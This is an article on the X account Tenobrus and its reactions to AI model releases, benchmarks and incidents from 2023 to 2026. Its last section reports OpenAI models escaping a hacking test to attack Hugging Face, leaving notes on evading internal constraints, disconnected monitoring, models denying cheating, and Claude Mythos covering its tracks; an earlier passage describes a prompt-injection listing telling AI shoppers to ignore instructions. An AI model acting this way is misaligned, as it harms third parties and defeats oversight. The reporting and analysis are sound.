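# Tenobrus on frontier AI models: reactions to releases and model behaviour, 2023 to 2026

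## The account, the surviving record and how newsletters use such posts

Tenobrus is a pseudonymous account on X, formerly Twitter, that posts jokes, social commentary and remarks on artificial intelligence. Its AI posts include reactions to new frontier models (the most capable models available or in development), mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The account comments on how these models write code, what they are like to talk to, where they fail and how their makers present them.

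The account's best-known posts have little to do with AI models. A March 2026 copy of SuperX's analytics page, *Get live statistics and analysis of Tenobrus's profile on X / Twitter*, lists 23,082 followers and 40,656 posts. These figures are probably some months older than the copy, since the page's activity log stops in mid-November 2025. The page also lists the account's sixteen most-liked posts, most of which are jokes or remarks on daily life. The second is a line of dating advice, and the third is a complaint about the phrase "top banana". Two quote OpenAI, but neither assesses a model. SuperX's written summary labels the account "The Entertainer" and does not mention AI.

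### The most-liked post

On 29 September 2025 Tenobrus wrote "i'm about to make ten million dollars" above an image, quoting a post by OpenAI. Tenobrus's post drew 140,556 likes and 4,191,473 views. SuperX preserves the quoted post's number but not its text, so the announcement has to be inferred. X encodes the posting time in each post's number, and this one decodes to 17:01 UTC, about three and a half hours before the joke.

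That day OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a shopping feature described in its *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025). The feature let American users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each sale. LatestLY (2025) reproduces OpenAI's announcement on X. The joke about sudden wealth very probably refers to this feature, though the identification rests on date and subject. The newsletter issue AI News' *Claude is all you need* (2025) also lists new parental controls for ChatGPT among OpenAI's announcements of those days, but the joke fits a shopping feature much better, and AI News counted the Instant Checkout post among the issue's top tweets.

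Many other people mocked the feature. Futurism's *OpenAI Ridiculed for Its Latest Cash Grab* describes a mock Etsy listing for scented candles at $7,999.99, with a headline telling any AI that read it to ignore its instructions and buy them. Futurism does not name the listing's maker, so the article is not evidence of what Tenobrus's image contained. The joke depends on a real weakness, because text planted on a web page can redirect a model that reads the page.

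The view count was about 180 times the follower count, so the post must have reached far beyond the account's regular readers. These figures don't show whether Tenobrus is a good judge of AI models. A like means that somebody enjoyed a line or agreed with it, and this post made no claim about a model that anyone could check. The dating advice had even more views, about 6.6 million, which also suggests that reach is a poor measure of expertise in language models.

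### What survives of the posts

Outside X the record is patchy, consisting of lists like SuperX's, scattered copies of single posts, and quotations in newsletters. A list ranked by likes is a poor guide to technical commentary. A remark that a coding agent (a model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human help) gets lost in a large project would interest far fewer people than a joke about dating, so it would rank much lower. SuperX's list has sixteen of 40,656 posts, about one in 2,500, and the last of them has 10,837 likes. On 13 November 2025 Tenobrus quoted an Anthropic announcement, adding "prepare yourselves" and an image. That post had 302 likes in SuperX's log and would have needed about 36 times as many to make the list. Some replies in the log have between three and ten likes.

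SuperX has a second list, apparently ranked by replies, which favours provocations and open invitations to answer. The closest thing on it to a judgement on software is a complaint that good note-taking software does not exist. The absence of model reviews from both lists is therefore almost no evidence of how often Tenobrus wrote them.

Backlist, a daily selection from one person's X timeline, uses a language model to score each post for substance and ignores engagement. It should therefore include some technical remarks that drew little engagement, provided that the timeline contains them and the model can identify substance. AI News checked 544 X accounts, 12 Reddit forums and 23 Discord servers for its issue of 26 to 29 September 2025, but product announcements from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and the code editor Cursor took four of the six places in its engagement ranking. A newsletter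 that quotes Tenobrus on a model has the opposite bias to SuperX, because its editor picks the posts about models and leaves out the jokes.

People look for expert opinion on X mainly because the experts are there, so a small account can reach people who build the models. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), model releases, research papers, hiring moves and technical arguments circulate on X in real time, often before other media catch up. The researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a post there in 2025. Axios adds that AI enthusiasts remain a tiny subset of X's users, and that X had 125 million daily mobile users in January 2026, fewer than the 141.5 million on its competitor Threads.

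### Reactions, benchmarks and company reports

A release reaction is a user's public comment on a new model in the hours or weeks after its launch. It competes for attention with more formal evidence from benchmarks and developers' own model reports. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. A model report, usually called a system card or model card, describes the tests the developer ran before release, including tests for misaligned behaviour, where a model pursues something its developers or users did not intend.

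Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on the same day as Instant Checkout, had a benchmark score, a developer's report and user reactions. AI News gives its score on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, as 77.2%. Anthropic's system card reported less sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and described an audit of the model's internal workings. Users on Reddit wrote that it felt faster and better in everyday work. The score allows a comparison with other models on the same tasks, but it is weak evidence about performance on other tasks. Anthropic could look inside the model, which outsiders could not do, but it also chose what to test and publish. The Reddit users tried the model on their own work, but they had no common standard, and some of them may simply have been excited.

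Benchmarks can also account for price. On a chart of cost against score, the Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without being worse on the other. Users make similar comparisons informally. One programmer switched from GPT-5 in Cursor to the editor's automatic setting, estimating that it gave 80% of the quality in a quarter of the time. If that estimate is right, neither option is better on both speed and quality, so the choice depends on whether the extra quality is worth the wait.

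Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, publishes a large, sorted set of reactions with each major release because he thinks benchmarks have lost much of their value for choosing between the leading models. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* (2026) begins, "Benchmarks have never been less useful for telling us which models are best." Mowshowitz grants that they give a general sense of the landscape, but thinks comparing the top few requires using the models, talking to them, collecting reports from others and working through the contradictions.

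### How Mowshowitz assembles a set of reactions

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* (August 2025) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-5 and explained more of it than usual, because the release had put the method under strain. It was one of several posts on the model. An earlier one covered basic facts, benchmarks and the model card, and this one presented what outsiders thought. Mowshowitz said that a post the next day would give his overall assessment, after most of a week of using the model himself.

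Mowshowitz drew on posts on X, complaints on the Reddit forum r/chatgpt, the split of opinion among his own followers, and replies to an X user called Roon, who had asked what people thought of the new model. So many people had written about GPT-5 that he cut more than usual, while trying to keep the proportions of the original sample "as best I could". Readers can't check this, because the post doesn't say how many reactions he read or left out.

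The remaining reactions were ordered roughly from positive to negative, ending with the dispute over an older model, GPT-4o. The first came from the economist Tyler Cowen, who called GPT-5 the best learning tool he had. Cursor users, who disagreed about speed, appeared further down, followed by the sceptics. Theme headings divide the list, so programmers can go straight to what other programmers said.

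Mowshowitz also comments between the quotations, and these comments provide much of the value. When one user complained that GPT-5 lied even more than its predecessor o3, Mowshowitz noted not having seen the claim elsewhere. Another user in the same collection had praised the thinking version for being more honest than o3. When Colin Fraser posted puzzles that made GPT-5 look foolish, Mowshowitz pointed out that Fraser seeks out the cases where models look most foolish, but thought the exercise worth doing. Mowshowitz ended by agreeing with what seemed to be the median reply to Roon, that GPT-5 was a good model but not a great one.

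### Which GPT-5?

A more basic difficulty was that readers often could not tell which model a reaction was about. OpenAI had used the name GPT-5 for a quick basic model, a reasoning model (GPT-5-Thinking) trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and a stronger Pro version. In ChatGPT, an automatic router chose between the quick and thinking versions for each request, unless a paying user picked a model by hand.

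The router did not choose reliably. Ethan Mollick, a business professor with early access, found that it treated one of his harder requests as easy around two thirds of the time. He said that a user who asked "GPT-5" might get the best AI available or one of the worst, and that the model might change within a single conversation. This helps explain the verdicts in Mowshowitz's collection. One user rated the basic version at or slightly below GPT-4o and the thinking version above o3, and the programmer Taelin said much the same. Someone who wrote only "GPT-5 is bad" could have been correctly describing a different model from the one readers had in mind.

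The ambiguity also affected developers who used GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface. They could set how much effort it put into reasoning, and Ben Hylak reported that at the minimal setting it behaved "like a completely different model". On 9 August OpenAI put the thinking and Pro versions in ChatGPT's main menu and let users check which model had handled a request. This helped with later posts but didn't clarify earlier ones, including many from the first days, when the router was at its worst and usage limits were tight.

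### What a collection of reactions can prove

Companies change their products after release, so a reaction may describe something that no longer exists by the time anyone reads it. The router was an unusually bad case of this. It changed within days, as did usage limits and access to GPT-4o.

A second weakness is that the users select themselves. Mowshowitz's followers on X, a crowd Mowshowitz calls relatively sophisticated, split roughly evenly over GPT-5. The mood on r/chatgpt was furious, and one complaint got 5,400 likes in twelve hours. Neither group represents the public, since by Mowshowitz's figure 98% of ChatGPT users use it for free. Collecting more posts from the same places would only give a more exact picture of the people who post there.

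Some posts report tests without giving the prompts. The mathematician Daniel Litt tried GPT-5 on a set of questions slightly too hard for earlier models, and reported that the Pro version still failed and cited a paper that does not exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for the plot of a short story in his own series and thought the results were far off. Both are competent judges of their material, but a reader cannot repeat either test without the exact questions and answers. Agnes Callard's test is easier to repeat because she published the two passages she had asked GPT-5 to correct. Keeping prompts secret does have an advantage, because a company can train a model, by accident or on purpose, to pass a public benchmark but not a test it has never seen.

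Defenders of the practice reply that users notice what benchmarks miss. Their best example is the GPT-5 launch, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o without warning. Scores for mathematics or coding could not have revealed how attached many users were to GPT-4o's personality, the stable manner a model shows in conversation. These users found GPT-5 curt, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of its qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

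The reply is partly right. Reactions are strong evidence that a behaviour occurs, and a single checkable example is enough to expose a failure mode, a recurring way in which a model goes wrong, once others find the same thing. Reactions are much weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is, and weaker still of its causes. With GPT-4o, users and the newsletter never agreed on the cause of the outcry. Mowshowitz attributed much of it to a liking for flattery. When one Reddit user objected that GPT-4o had simply been better at creative work, he answered "Uh huh." Yudkowsky was more guarded, and wrote only that this was the reaction to expect if OpenAI had made progress against sycophancy and manipulation.

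## Reactions to new models from 2023 to 2025

Nearly all of Tenobrus's surviving comments on AI from these years date from a single month. The log on SuperX runs from 18 October to 16 November 2025 and has fewer than a dozen posts about AI models or products. SuperX has no posts from 2023, and none of its nine posts from 2024 names a model, though OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that year. SuperX therefore has no verdict from Tenobrus on o1, o3, Claude 4 or GPT-5, but its lists omit most of the account's posts.

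The log also has no entries from 31 October to 6 November, although it has sixteen for 28 October alone, so SuperX probably missed some posts. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November, and none of the log's twenty entries for that day mentions it. Tenobrus may have discussed the model elsewhere or later, but doesn't seem to have reviewed every model on the day it came out.

### A bar for AGI

On 19 October Tenobrus asked followers whether artificial superintelligence would arrive by 2035 and, if so, whether OpenAI would build it. Tenobrus did not give an answer in the post, which received four replies.

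Three days later Tenobrus set out a personal test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A language model would pass if it could take a subject and return "a sourced and opinionated blog post" at least as good as one by Scott Alexander, a blogger known for long essays that work through conflicting evidence. Tenobrus called anything less "just sparkling synthesis", a play on the rule that only wine from Champagne may be called champagne.

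The joke implies that the models of October 2025 could gather and summarise material but could not yet form a view worth reading. This complaint is more specific than most reactions to releases. Benchmarks are poor at testing whether a model can form such a view because an essay has no answer key, but a reader who knows the subject can check the sources and judge whether the argument follows from them.

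The test is unfinished, though, because Tenobrus did not choose subjects or judges, or say how many attempts a model gets. One excellent essay on a well-covered topic would not show that a model could write another on an obscure one. A blind comparison of essays by Alexander and by a model, scored by readers, would give stronger evidence, although Alexander's regular readers might recognise his style. The test is also narrow for something called AGI, since a model could write a fine essay and still fail to finish a software project, or the reverse.

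Within five weeks of this verdict, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released new leading models, so it describes models that were about to be replaced. The log ends too early to show whether Tenobrus thought any of the new models met the bar.

### First impressions and everyday use

Seventeen minutes after the AGI post, Tenobrus posted about Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with ChatGPT built in, which had launched less than a day before. This is the closest thing in the log to a release reaction. Based on a first look, Tenobrus saw "a pretty high chance" of adopting Atlas as an everyday browser and thought it looked "genuinely extremely useful", but expected to find rough edges. The log has no later post about whether Tenobrus adopted it.

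A post of 29 October is better evidence, because it describes actual use. Tenobrus was answering another user who, to judge from the replies, doubted that people use chatbots much outside work. Tenobrus objected that almost everyone they knew did, and then listed seven things they had asked ChatGPT to do in the past week:

- turn a chart found online into a chart of its rate of change
- search the web every week for local events and suggest ten
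- recommend classic philosophy books
- find attractions similar to Meow Wolf, a company that builds immersive art exhibitions
- analyse, with sources, how developers use the programming language Rust for games
- interpret a photograph of five tarot cards
- identify a song from half-remembered lyrics

The list shows what Tenobrus found worth asking, but not how good the answers were. Some would have been easy to check, since people usually recognise the right song when they hear it, and anyone can compare a few points on the new chart with the slope of the old one. Book recommendations take longer to judge, and a tarot reading has no correct answer. The weekly event search is probably the best sign of satisfaction, since Tenobrus had set it to repeat and could have cancelled it.

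In the request about Rust, Tenobrus asked for sources and analysis, which is most of the AGI test without the opinion. So Tenobrus was regularly using the "synthesis" that he or she had teased in the complaint a week earlier. The two posts are consistent, because a tool can be useful every day and still fall well short of a good essayist.

The post mentions ChatGPT but doesn't specify a model. Given the confusion over GPT-5's router, it is unclear whether the answer came from a quick model or a reasoning model. The acquaintances of someone who posts constantly about technology are also a poor sample for estimating how many people use chatbots outside work.

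### Planning and coding

Tenobrus's most detailed technical claim in the log is about a cooking machine. On 28 October Tenobrus mocked a kitchen gadget for automating only the easy parts of cooking, and proposed instead a box the size of a large microwave. Cameras would identify the ingredients, a language model trained further on recipes would write a plan, and slicers and mechanical arms would carry it out. Tenobrus thought such a machine was "within sight".

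In Tenobrus's sketch, a language model of "passable quality" would do for the planning, but the self-cleaning function would have to be really good. The first claim is plausible, since recipes are plentiful and most are already plans. The second probably understates the difficulty, because food is soft, wet and irregular, and picking up half an onion is a different problem from writing "chop the onion". Tenobrus described no prototype or trial, so the post is best read as a guess about engineering.

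The log contains no verdict on coding ability, the usual subject of release reactions. The closest entry is a joke from 24 October about hurrying home from a long day of flying to "optimize some agentic b2b saas workflows". It parodies how companies sell AI agents, but doesn't show whether Tenobrus thought the agents worked.

### Two reactions to Anthropic

Two more posts quote announcements by Anthropic. Their text is missing from SuperX, but their posting times help to identify them.

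The first announcement went out at 17:18 UTC on 29 October, the day Anthropic published research on whether its Claude models can notice their own internal states. The researchers planted a pattern of activity representing a concept inside the network, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The most successful model detected the planted concept about a fifth of the time. Tenobrus quoted the announcement with an image and wrote that people fail to appreciate how "weird our world has already become". If the identification is right, this is the log's only reaction to something like a model's inner life. The post got 1,108 likes, more than five times as many as the AGI test. It isn't a judgement of model personality, and it doesn't show whether Tenobrus believed the result.

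Tenobrus responded "prepare yourselves" to the second announcement, made at 18:13 UTC on 13 November. That day Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which hackers used Claude to do most of the work of breaking into organisations. It also published a study of political even-handedness in Claude, but the post reads as a warning, which fits the hacking report much better. If the post was about that report, Tenobrus was predicting more attacks of the same kind.

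According to the hacking report, Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Tenobrus didn't address this in the two-word post, and the attached image may have been just a joke.

### The coding models of November 2025

The last post in the log is from 16 November, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The log therefore doesn't include Tenobrus's view on the debate that followed about whether coding agents had just crossed a threshold.

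Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) made the largest claim, calling the model "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use". Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog on language models, was more cautious that day. His post *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) described the release as an attempt to retake the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Google's Gemini 3, both less than a week old. Willison had used a preview of Opus 4.5 for a weekend of real programming work. When his access expired, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He concluded that his work had not shown a difference between the two models, not that they were equally good.

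Willison later took a stronger view. In his introduction to posts tagged "november-2025-inflection", he wrote that the month "felt like an inflection point for coding agents". He credits Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1 Codex with making agents more useful "in a very noticeable way". One of the posts discusses Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic whose projects grew from simple programs for collecting YouTube data to rewriting scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library, in another programming language.

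A sceptic's change of mind is stronger evidence than an enthusiast's approval, but a collection with "inflection" in its name will naturally attract people who changed their minds. Programmers who noticed no change had less reason to write about it. The later judgement does have the advantage of being based on months of use, rather than a weekend like the first.

A hypothetical calculation shows how both of Willison's impressions could be accurate. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, a new model halves this to 0.5%, and nobody corrects the mistakes along the way.

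| Length of task | Chance of no mistakes, old model | Chance of no mistakes, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 95% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 61% |

A programmer who checks the work every ten steps would find a problem in about four of forty checks with the old model and two of forty with the new one, a difference that is easy to miss over a weekend. For someone who hands over a hundred steps at once, the success rate would rise from about one in three to three in five, and the new model would feel like a different kind of tool. It would still fail at about two in five of these long tasks, so a programmer could insist that Opus 4.5 needed constant supervision and still agree with Willison about the improvement.

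The kind of task also matters. A coding agent can run its own code, so it can fix many of its mistakes if something reveals them. Woolf's rewrite of scikit-learn is close to ideal because the original library supplies correct answers to compare against. An old company system is much harder to work on. Its rules may exist only in the heads of the people who maintain it, and new code can pass every test and still break one of those rules. An agent that works well alone on a rewrite like Woolf's may need someone watching it throughout its work on the company system.

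Price probably contributed too. Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) for input and $25 for output, a third of the previous Opus price. Agents use many tokens reading files and running tests, so a lower price lets users attempt longer jobs and more retries. Willison noted that Opus 4.5 could take in 200,000 tokens at once, the same as Sonnet. The amount of text it could take in therefore can't explain any advantage over Sonnet.

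How much supervision a model needs also depends on whether it can be trusted to stay within its instructions, and the companies disclosed very different amounts of information about this. In *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's 150-page model card with Google's brief overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.5 was the most aligned frontier model to date, though "with many subtleties". Mowshowitz complained that both companies mentioned tests without giving the results, Google far more often. Even if Anthropic's claim was fully accurate, programmers could not have used it to decide how closely to watch the code, since an aligned model can still misunderstand its instructions.

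Newer models had replaced the ones in these arguments by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in 2026. The arguments still help explain why competent users disagreed in November 2025, but they are a poor guide to how much supervision a current coding agent needs.

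## Reactions in 2026: coding benchmarks and the attack on Hugging Face

Tenobrus's earliest known verdict on a model in 2026 dates from July. Zvi Mowshowitz's earlier *Opus 4.7 Part 2* quotes dozens of users on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but not Tenobrus. Two posts survive from July. One compares the benchmark charts of two companies that sell coding tools. In the other, Tenobrus reacts with alarm to news about OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No later Tenobrus post on AI is known from 2026.

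### One model on two charts

On 8 July Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a coding model called SWE-1.7. Devin Desktop advertised it on X as offering "near-frontier performance at a fraction of the cost". Tenobrus (2026) thought SWE-1.7 was "looking pretty great" on Cognition's chart, which used Cognition's benchmarks, while Composer 2.5, a rival model from Cursor, was "looking pretty terrible". Tenobrus added that Composer looked "pretty pareto-great" in Cursor's launch post, which used Cursor's benchmarks.

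The post ranked first for 9 July on Backscroll, which, like Backlist, selects posts for substance. Backscroll's copy breaks off at the words "imo this", and no fuller copy is known, so Tenobrus's opinion of the discrepancy is missing.

"Pareto" here refers to the Pareto frontier of cost against score. Composer 2.5 launched with 63.2% on CursorBench, Cursor's internal test, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor's CursorBench 3.1 table (2026) repeats that score and adds costs, along with results for newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These are six of the table's 28 entries, with the reasoning effort set for each model:

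| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 | Yes |
| Fable 5, low | 64.2% | $5.70 | No, GPT-5.5 is better and cheaper |
| Fable 5, medium | 69.8% | $8.27 | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, max | 64.8% | $11.02 | No, Fable 5 medium is better and cheaper |
| Fable 5, max | 72.9% | $18.02 | Yes |

Composer is the cheapest of the 28 entries and outscores 19 of them, so "Pareto-great" is a fair description.

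The best choice among the models on the frontier depends on how much work a failure causes. If the score is the share of tasks a model gets right, then on a thousand tasks Fable 5 at medium effort would solve 66 more than Composer and cost $7,720 more, or about $117 for each extra solution. That is worth paying if a programmer would need half a day to fix each failure, but not if the fix would take ten minutes. Small gaps in score deserve less attention because, as Cursor warns, they may not be statistically meaningful. The leaderboard in Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* draws error bars around its frontier for the same reason.

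Cursor had an interest in the result, but an outside tester found much the same thing. In Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026), Composer came third on a combined index of three coding tests with 62 points, behind Opus 4.7 (66) and GPT-5.5 (65), both at high effort. Composer's standard version cost $0.07 per task, against $4.10 for Opus and $4.82 for GPT-5.5. Composer's score makes it hard to believe that the model is terrible in general. The test dates from May, though, so it doesn't show whether SWE-1.7 is better.

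### How both charts could be honest

Cursor's table has no entry for SWE-1.7 either, so neither it nor the Artificial Analysis test contradicts Cognition's claims for that model. Cursor and Cognition do disagree about where Composer stands relative to the big laboratories' models. In mekpro's Hacker News thread *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence*, a user called pants2 made the same observation as Tenobrus, noting that the two charts look alike except that Composer sits "at a completely different spot".

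The tasks are probably the largest cause. Epoch AI explains that CursorBench uses ambiguous, multi-file tasks that Cursor takes from real sessions in its editor. The SWE-1.7 chart very probably used FrontierCode, Cognition's main public benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent gets a real issue from an open-source project and has to produce a fix that the project's maintainers would accept. Hidden tests and a maintainer's checklist determine the score, which drops to zero if the fix breaks any essential rule on the list. Working code that ignores a project's conventions could therefore score zero, even if it would do well under a looser grader.

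The scores of some models that neither company makes show how much this matters. The FrontierCode figures below come from Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* and cover the hardest set of tasks in the benchmark's first version. The CursorBench figures are each model's best score.

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | FrontierCode Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 6.3% |
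| Kimi K2.6 | 47.6% | 3.8% |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are nearly tied on Cursor's test, but Opus scores more than twice as high on Cognition's. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gets three quarters of Opus's score on Cursor's test and less than a third on Cognition's. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from an earlier Kimi model, so it may have lost ground on Cognition's chart for the same reason. Kimi comes proportionally closer to Opus's score when FrontierCode's easier tasks are included, with 37% to Opus's 51.8% on the broadest set.

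Effort settings can reverse a ranking on the same benchmark. On CursorBench, Composer beats GPT-5.5 at GPT-5.5's default medium effort by 63.2% to 59.2%, but loses by 1.1 points to GPT-5.5 at extra high effort. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer as pulling ahead on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. Epoch AI's chart of FrontierCode instead takes each model at its best setting, which helps models with several settings. Both conventions are defensible, since most people never change a default but someone with a hard problem will.

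Cursor sells a faster version of Composer 2.5 that it says has the same intelligence, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists it at six times the standard price. A competitor could accurately plot either version, so the choice of version also affects how cheap Composer looks. CloudPrice's *SWE 1.7 Lightning* lists the fast version of SWE-1.7 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens, slightly below Composer's fast price and five times Composer's standard price.

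The software that gives a model its tools and files is often called a harness. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* found that the choice among popular harnesses affected success less than the testers expected, but that the combination of harness and model could double the cost of a solved task, from $0.35 to $0.70. The harness may partly explain why Opus 4.7 cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.5 on CursorBench but slightly less in the Artificial Analysis test, which ran Opus in Anthropic's own software. The two tests also used different tasks, which could account for some of the change. The harness is less likely to explain Composer's poor result on Cognition's chart, because Cursor offers no outside access to the model and Cognition presumably had to test it in Cursor's own software.

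Pants2 suspected overfitting, with each company training its model on the same kind of user data it uses to build its test. This is plausible for CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor users, but less so for FrontierCode, whose tasks come from public projects. Still, a company that believes good code is code a maintainer would accept will probably train and test its model by that standard, and the model will do well without anyone cheating. Other commenters were harsher and accused Cognition of picking favourable benchmarks. Someone replied that the launch post also included two tests by outsiders, SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench.

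Tenobrus was right to name each benchmark's owner along with its result. A programmer choosing between the two tools would learn more by trying both on a few old problems from their own project, where they already know what a good fix looks like.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Later that month Tenobrus responded to a much more serious incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards that normally limit its models' hacking, and was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and targeted Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that the answers to the test might be there.

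On 24 July Reuters published new details from people familiar with the matter. Tenobrus quoted the report and wrote that "GPT 6" had been coordinating ways to free its own future instances from OpenAI's systems, and had attacked Hugging Face "for days before anyone there noticed". Tenobrus concluded that the models "are not aligned" and that the labs "are not capable of containing them", and begged readers to set aside any loyalty to open-source AI, America or an employer in the industry. When another user asked whether this was what opponents of AI had been warning about for years, Tenobrus answered "absolutely yes".

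The name GPT-6, which Tenobrus used, was a rumour. In Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, OpenAI identifies the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the unreleased model "almost certainly GPT-6" in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. Mowshowitz disagreed in *AI #179 Part 2*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was then in Washington to preview a new model, which Mowshowitz presumed to be GPT-6 and said was "definitively not" the one from the attack. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the rogue model. Tenobrus should have written "an unreleased OpenAI model", but the correction barely affects the argument, which depends on what the model did and whether OpenAI could stop it.

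The claim about days is better supported, though "there" could mean OpenAI or Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI seems to have found out several days later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, and Reuters' sources said it had missed the attack for about a week. The sentence is right if Tenobrus meant that nobody at OpenAI noticed, but unfair if it was about Hugging Face, which found the intruder first.

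### The notes

Tenobrus's claims about the notes went furthest beyond the evidence. Three sources told Reuters that, in one case, an agent left notes "apparently for future versions of itself" in OpenAI's infrastructure, explaining how agents could get free of the company's internal constraints. One of the three also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

The sources described the contents of the notes directly, but "apparently" indicates that the intended reader was a guess. An agent on a long job often writes notes to help it pick up the work later, and such a note could look like a message to a successor. The contents would be alarming either way. Reuters also wrote of "an agent" in "one case", which leaves open whether it was the same model that attacked Hugging Face. Tenobrus treated them as the same model and left out "apparently".

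Later evidence made the idea of coordination more credible. An essay in OODA Loop's *What Happened*, linked to a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, states that OpenAI models in training created a message board where they shared information about how to hack and cheat. It says they did this outside any hacking test and that OpenAI continued training them on that basis. If so, Tenobrus was closer to the truth than the Reuters report alone suggested. The essay is sharply critical of OpenAI, but investigators can examine a message board, which makes it better evidence than an anonymous description of some notes.

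### Misaligned models or a bad test

Scott Alexander, the blogger whose essays Tenobrus had made the standard for AGI, agreed that the models were misaligned. His post on Astral Codex Ten first lists several excuses, none of which changes his view: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had turned off some guardrails, and experts suspected that it had set up the environment badly. He argues that training on coding, hacking and similar tasks rewards success, so it produces models that pursue success in ways their developers never intended. OpenAI presumably never told the model to leave other companies alone, but a misaligned model was always likely to be one that followed its instructions literally.

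Schneier compares the models to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. People can never specify a goal completely, so a ban on stealing answers would only remove one unwanted route. Schneier thinks the model took the easier path because it didn't understand the difference between solving the problems and stealing the solutions. Alexander's account is similar, but he considers it possible that the model did understand. He cites an earlier case at Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test on a badly configured machine. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words showed Mythos working out how to cover its tracks.

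Clearer instructions from a developer could help a model that misunderstood the rules, but would do much less for one that understood them and carried on anyway. The Anthropic case proves only that a model can knowingly break rules, since it involved another company's model, and OpenAI had not released the evidence that would settle the question for its own. Alexander also mentions a case that points the other way, in which Mythos broke out to the internet and then posted details of its exploit on public websites, which would be odd for a model trying to hide.

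Several readers of Schneier's blog blamed OpenAI's engineers instead. One wrote that a secure environment would have contained the agent, and another had heard that the agent had a permitted connection to an outside service. If they are right, part of the failure was ordinary carelessness. That would make the models seem less unstoppable, but it would support Tenobrus's complaint about containment. It wouldn't weaken the complaint about alignment, because a gap in the environment doesn't explain why the models went through it and attacked a third party's systems.

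Models that are "not aligned" can differ widely in how badly they behave. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these models did, and a true rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. The attack on Hugging Face belongs in the milder category, since the models were trying to get test answers. If the notes about escaping internal constraints meant what Tenobrus thought, they would be a step towards the worse one.

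### From one company to all of them

Tenobrus wrote "the labs" although the news concerned only one, but the generalisation is partly justified. Jacen (2026) describes three incidents at Anthropic in which human error had again left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet. In one, malicious software from the test reached 15 outside machines. In another, the model copied a live database. In the third, the model stopped its attack after identifying the target as outside the exercise. Anthropic managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

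The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested attempted to cheat on its hacking tests at least occasionally. Axios reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating means any forbidden or out-of-scope action, so these are not escape rates. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in ten runs is about 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56% for Mythos Preview, so an environment that is safe only when the model behaves will fail quickly. The institute also found that models often denied cheating when questioned afterwards, so asking them is a poor way to detect it.

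The incidents show that the labs did not contain their models, but the claim that they cannot is still a prediction. At both OpenAI and Anthropic a test environment failed, at least partly through mistakes that better engineering could prevent, and Anthropic's third incident ended because the model stopped. The public versions of OpenAI's models also had stronger safeguards than the ones in the test. People inside the industry still took the prediction seriously. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told the team to remember the attack as "the first true AI safety incident". Roon, an OpenAI researcher, also seemed shaken, judging from Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

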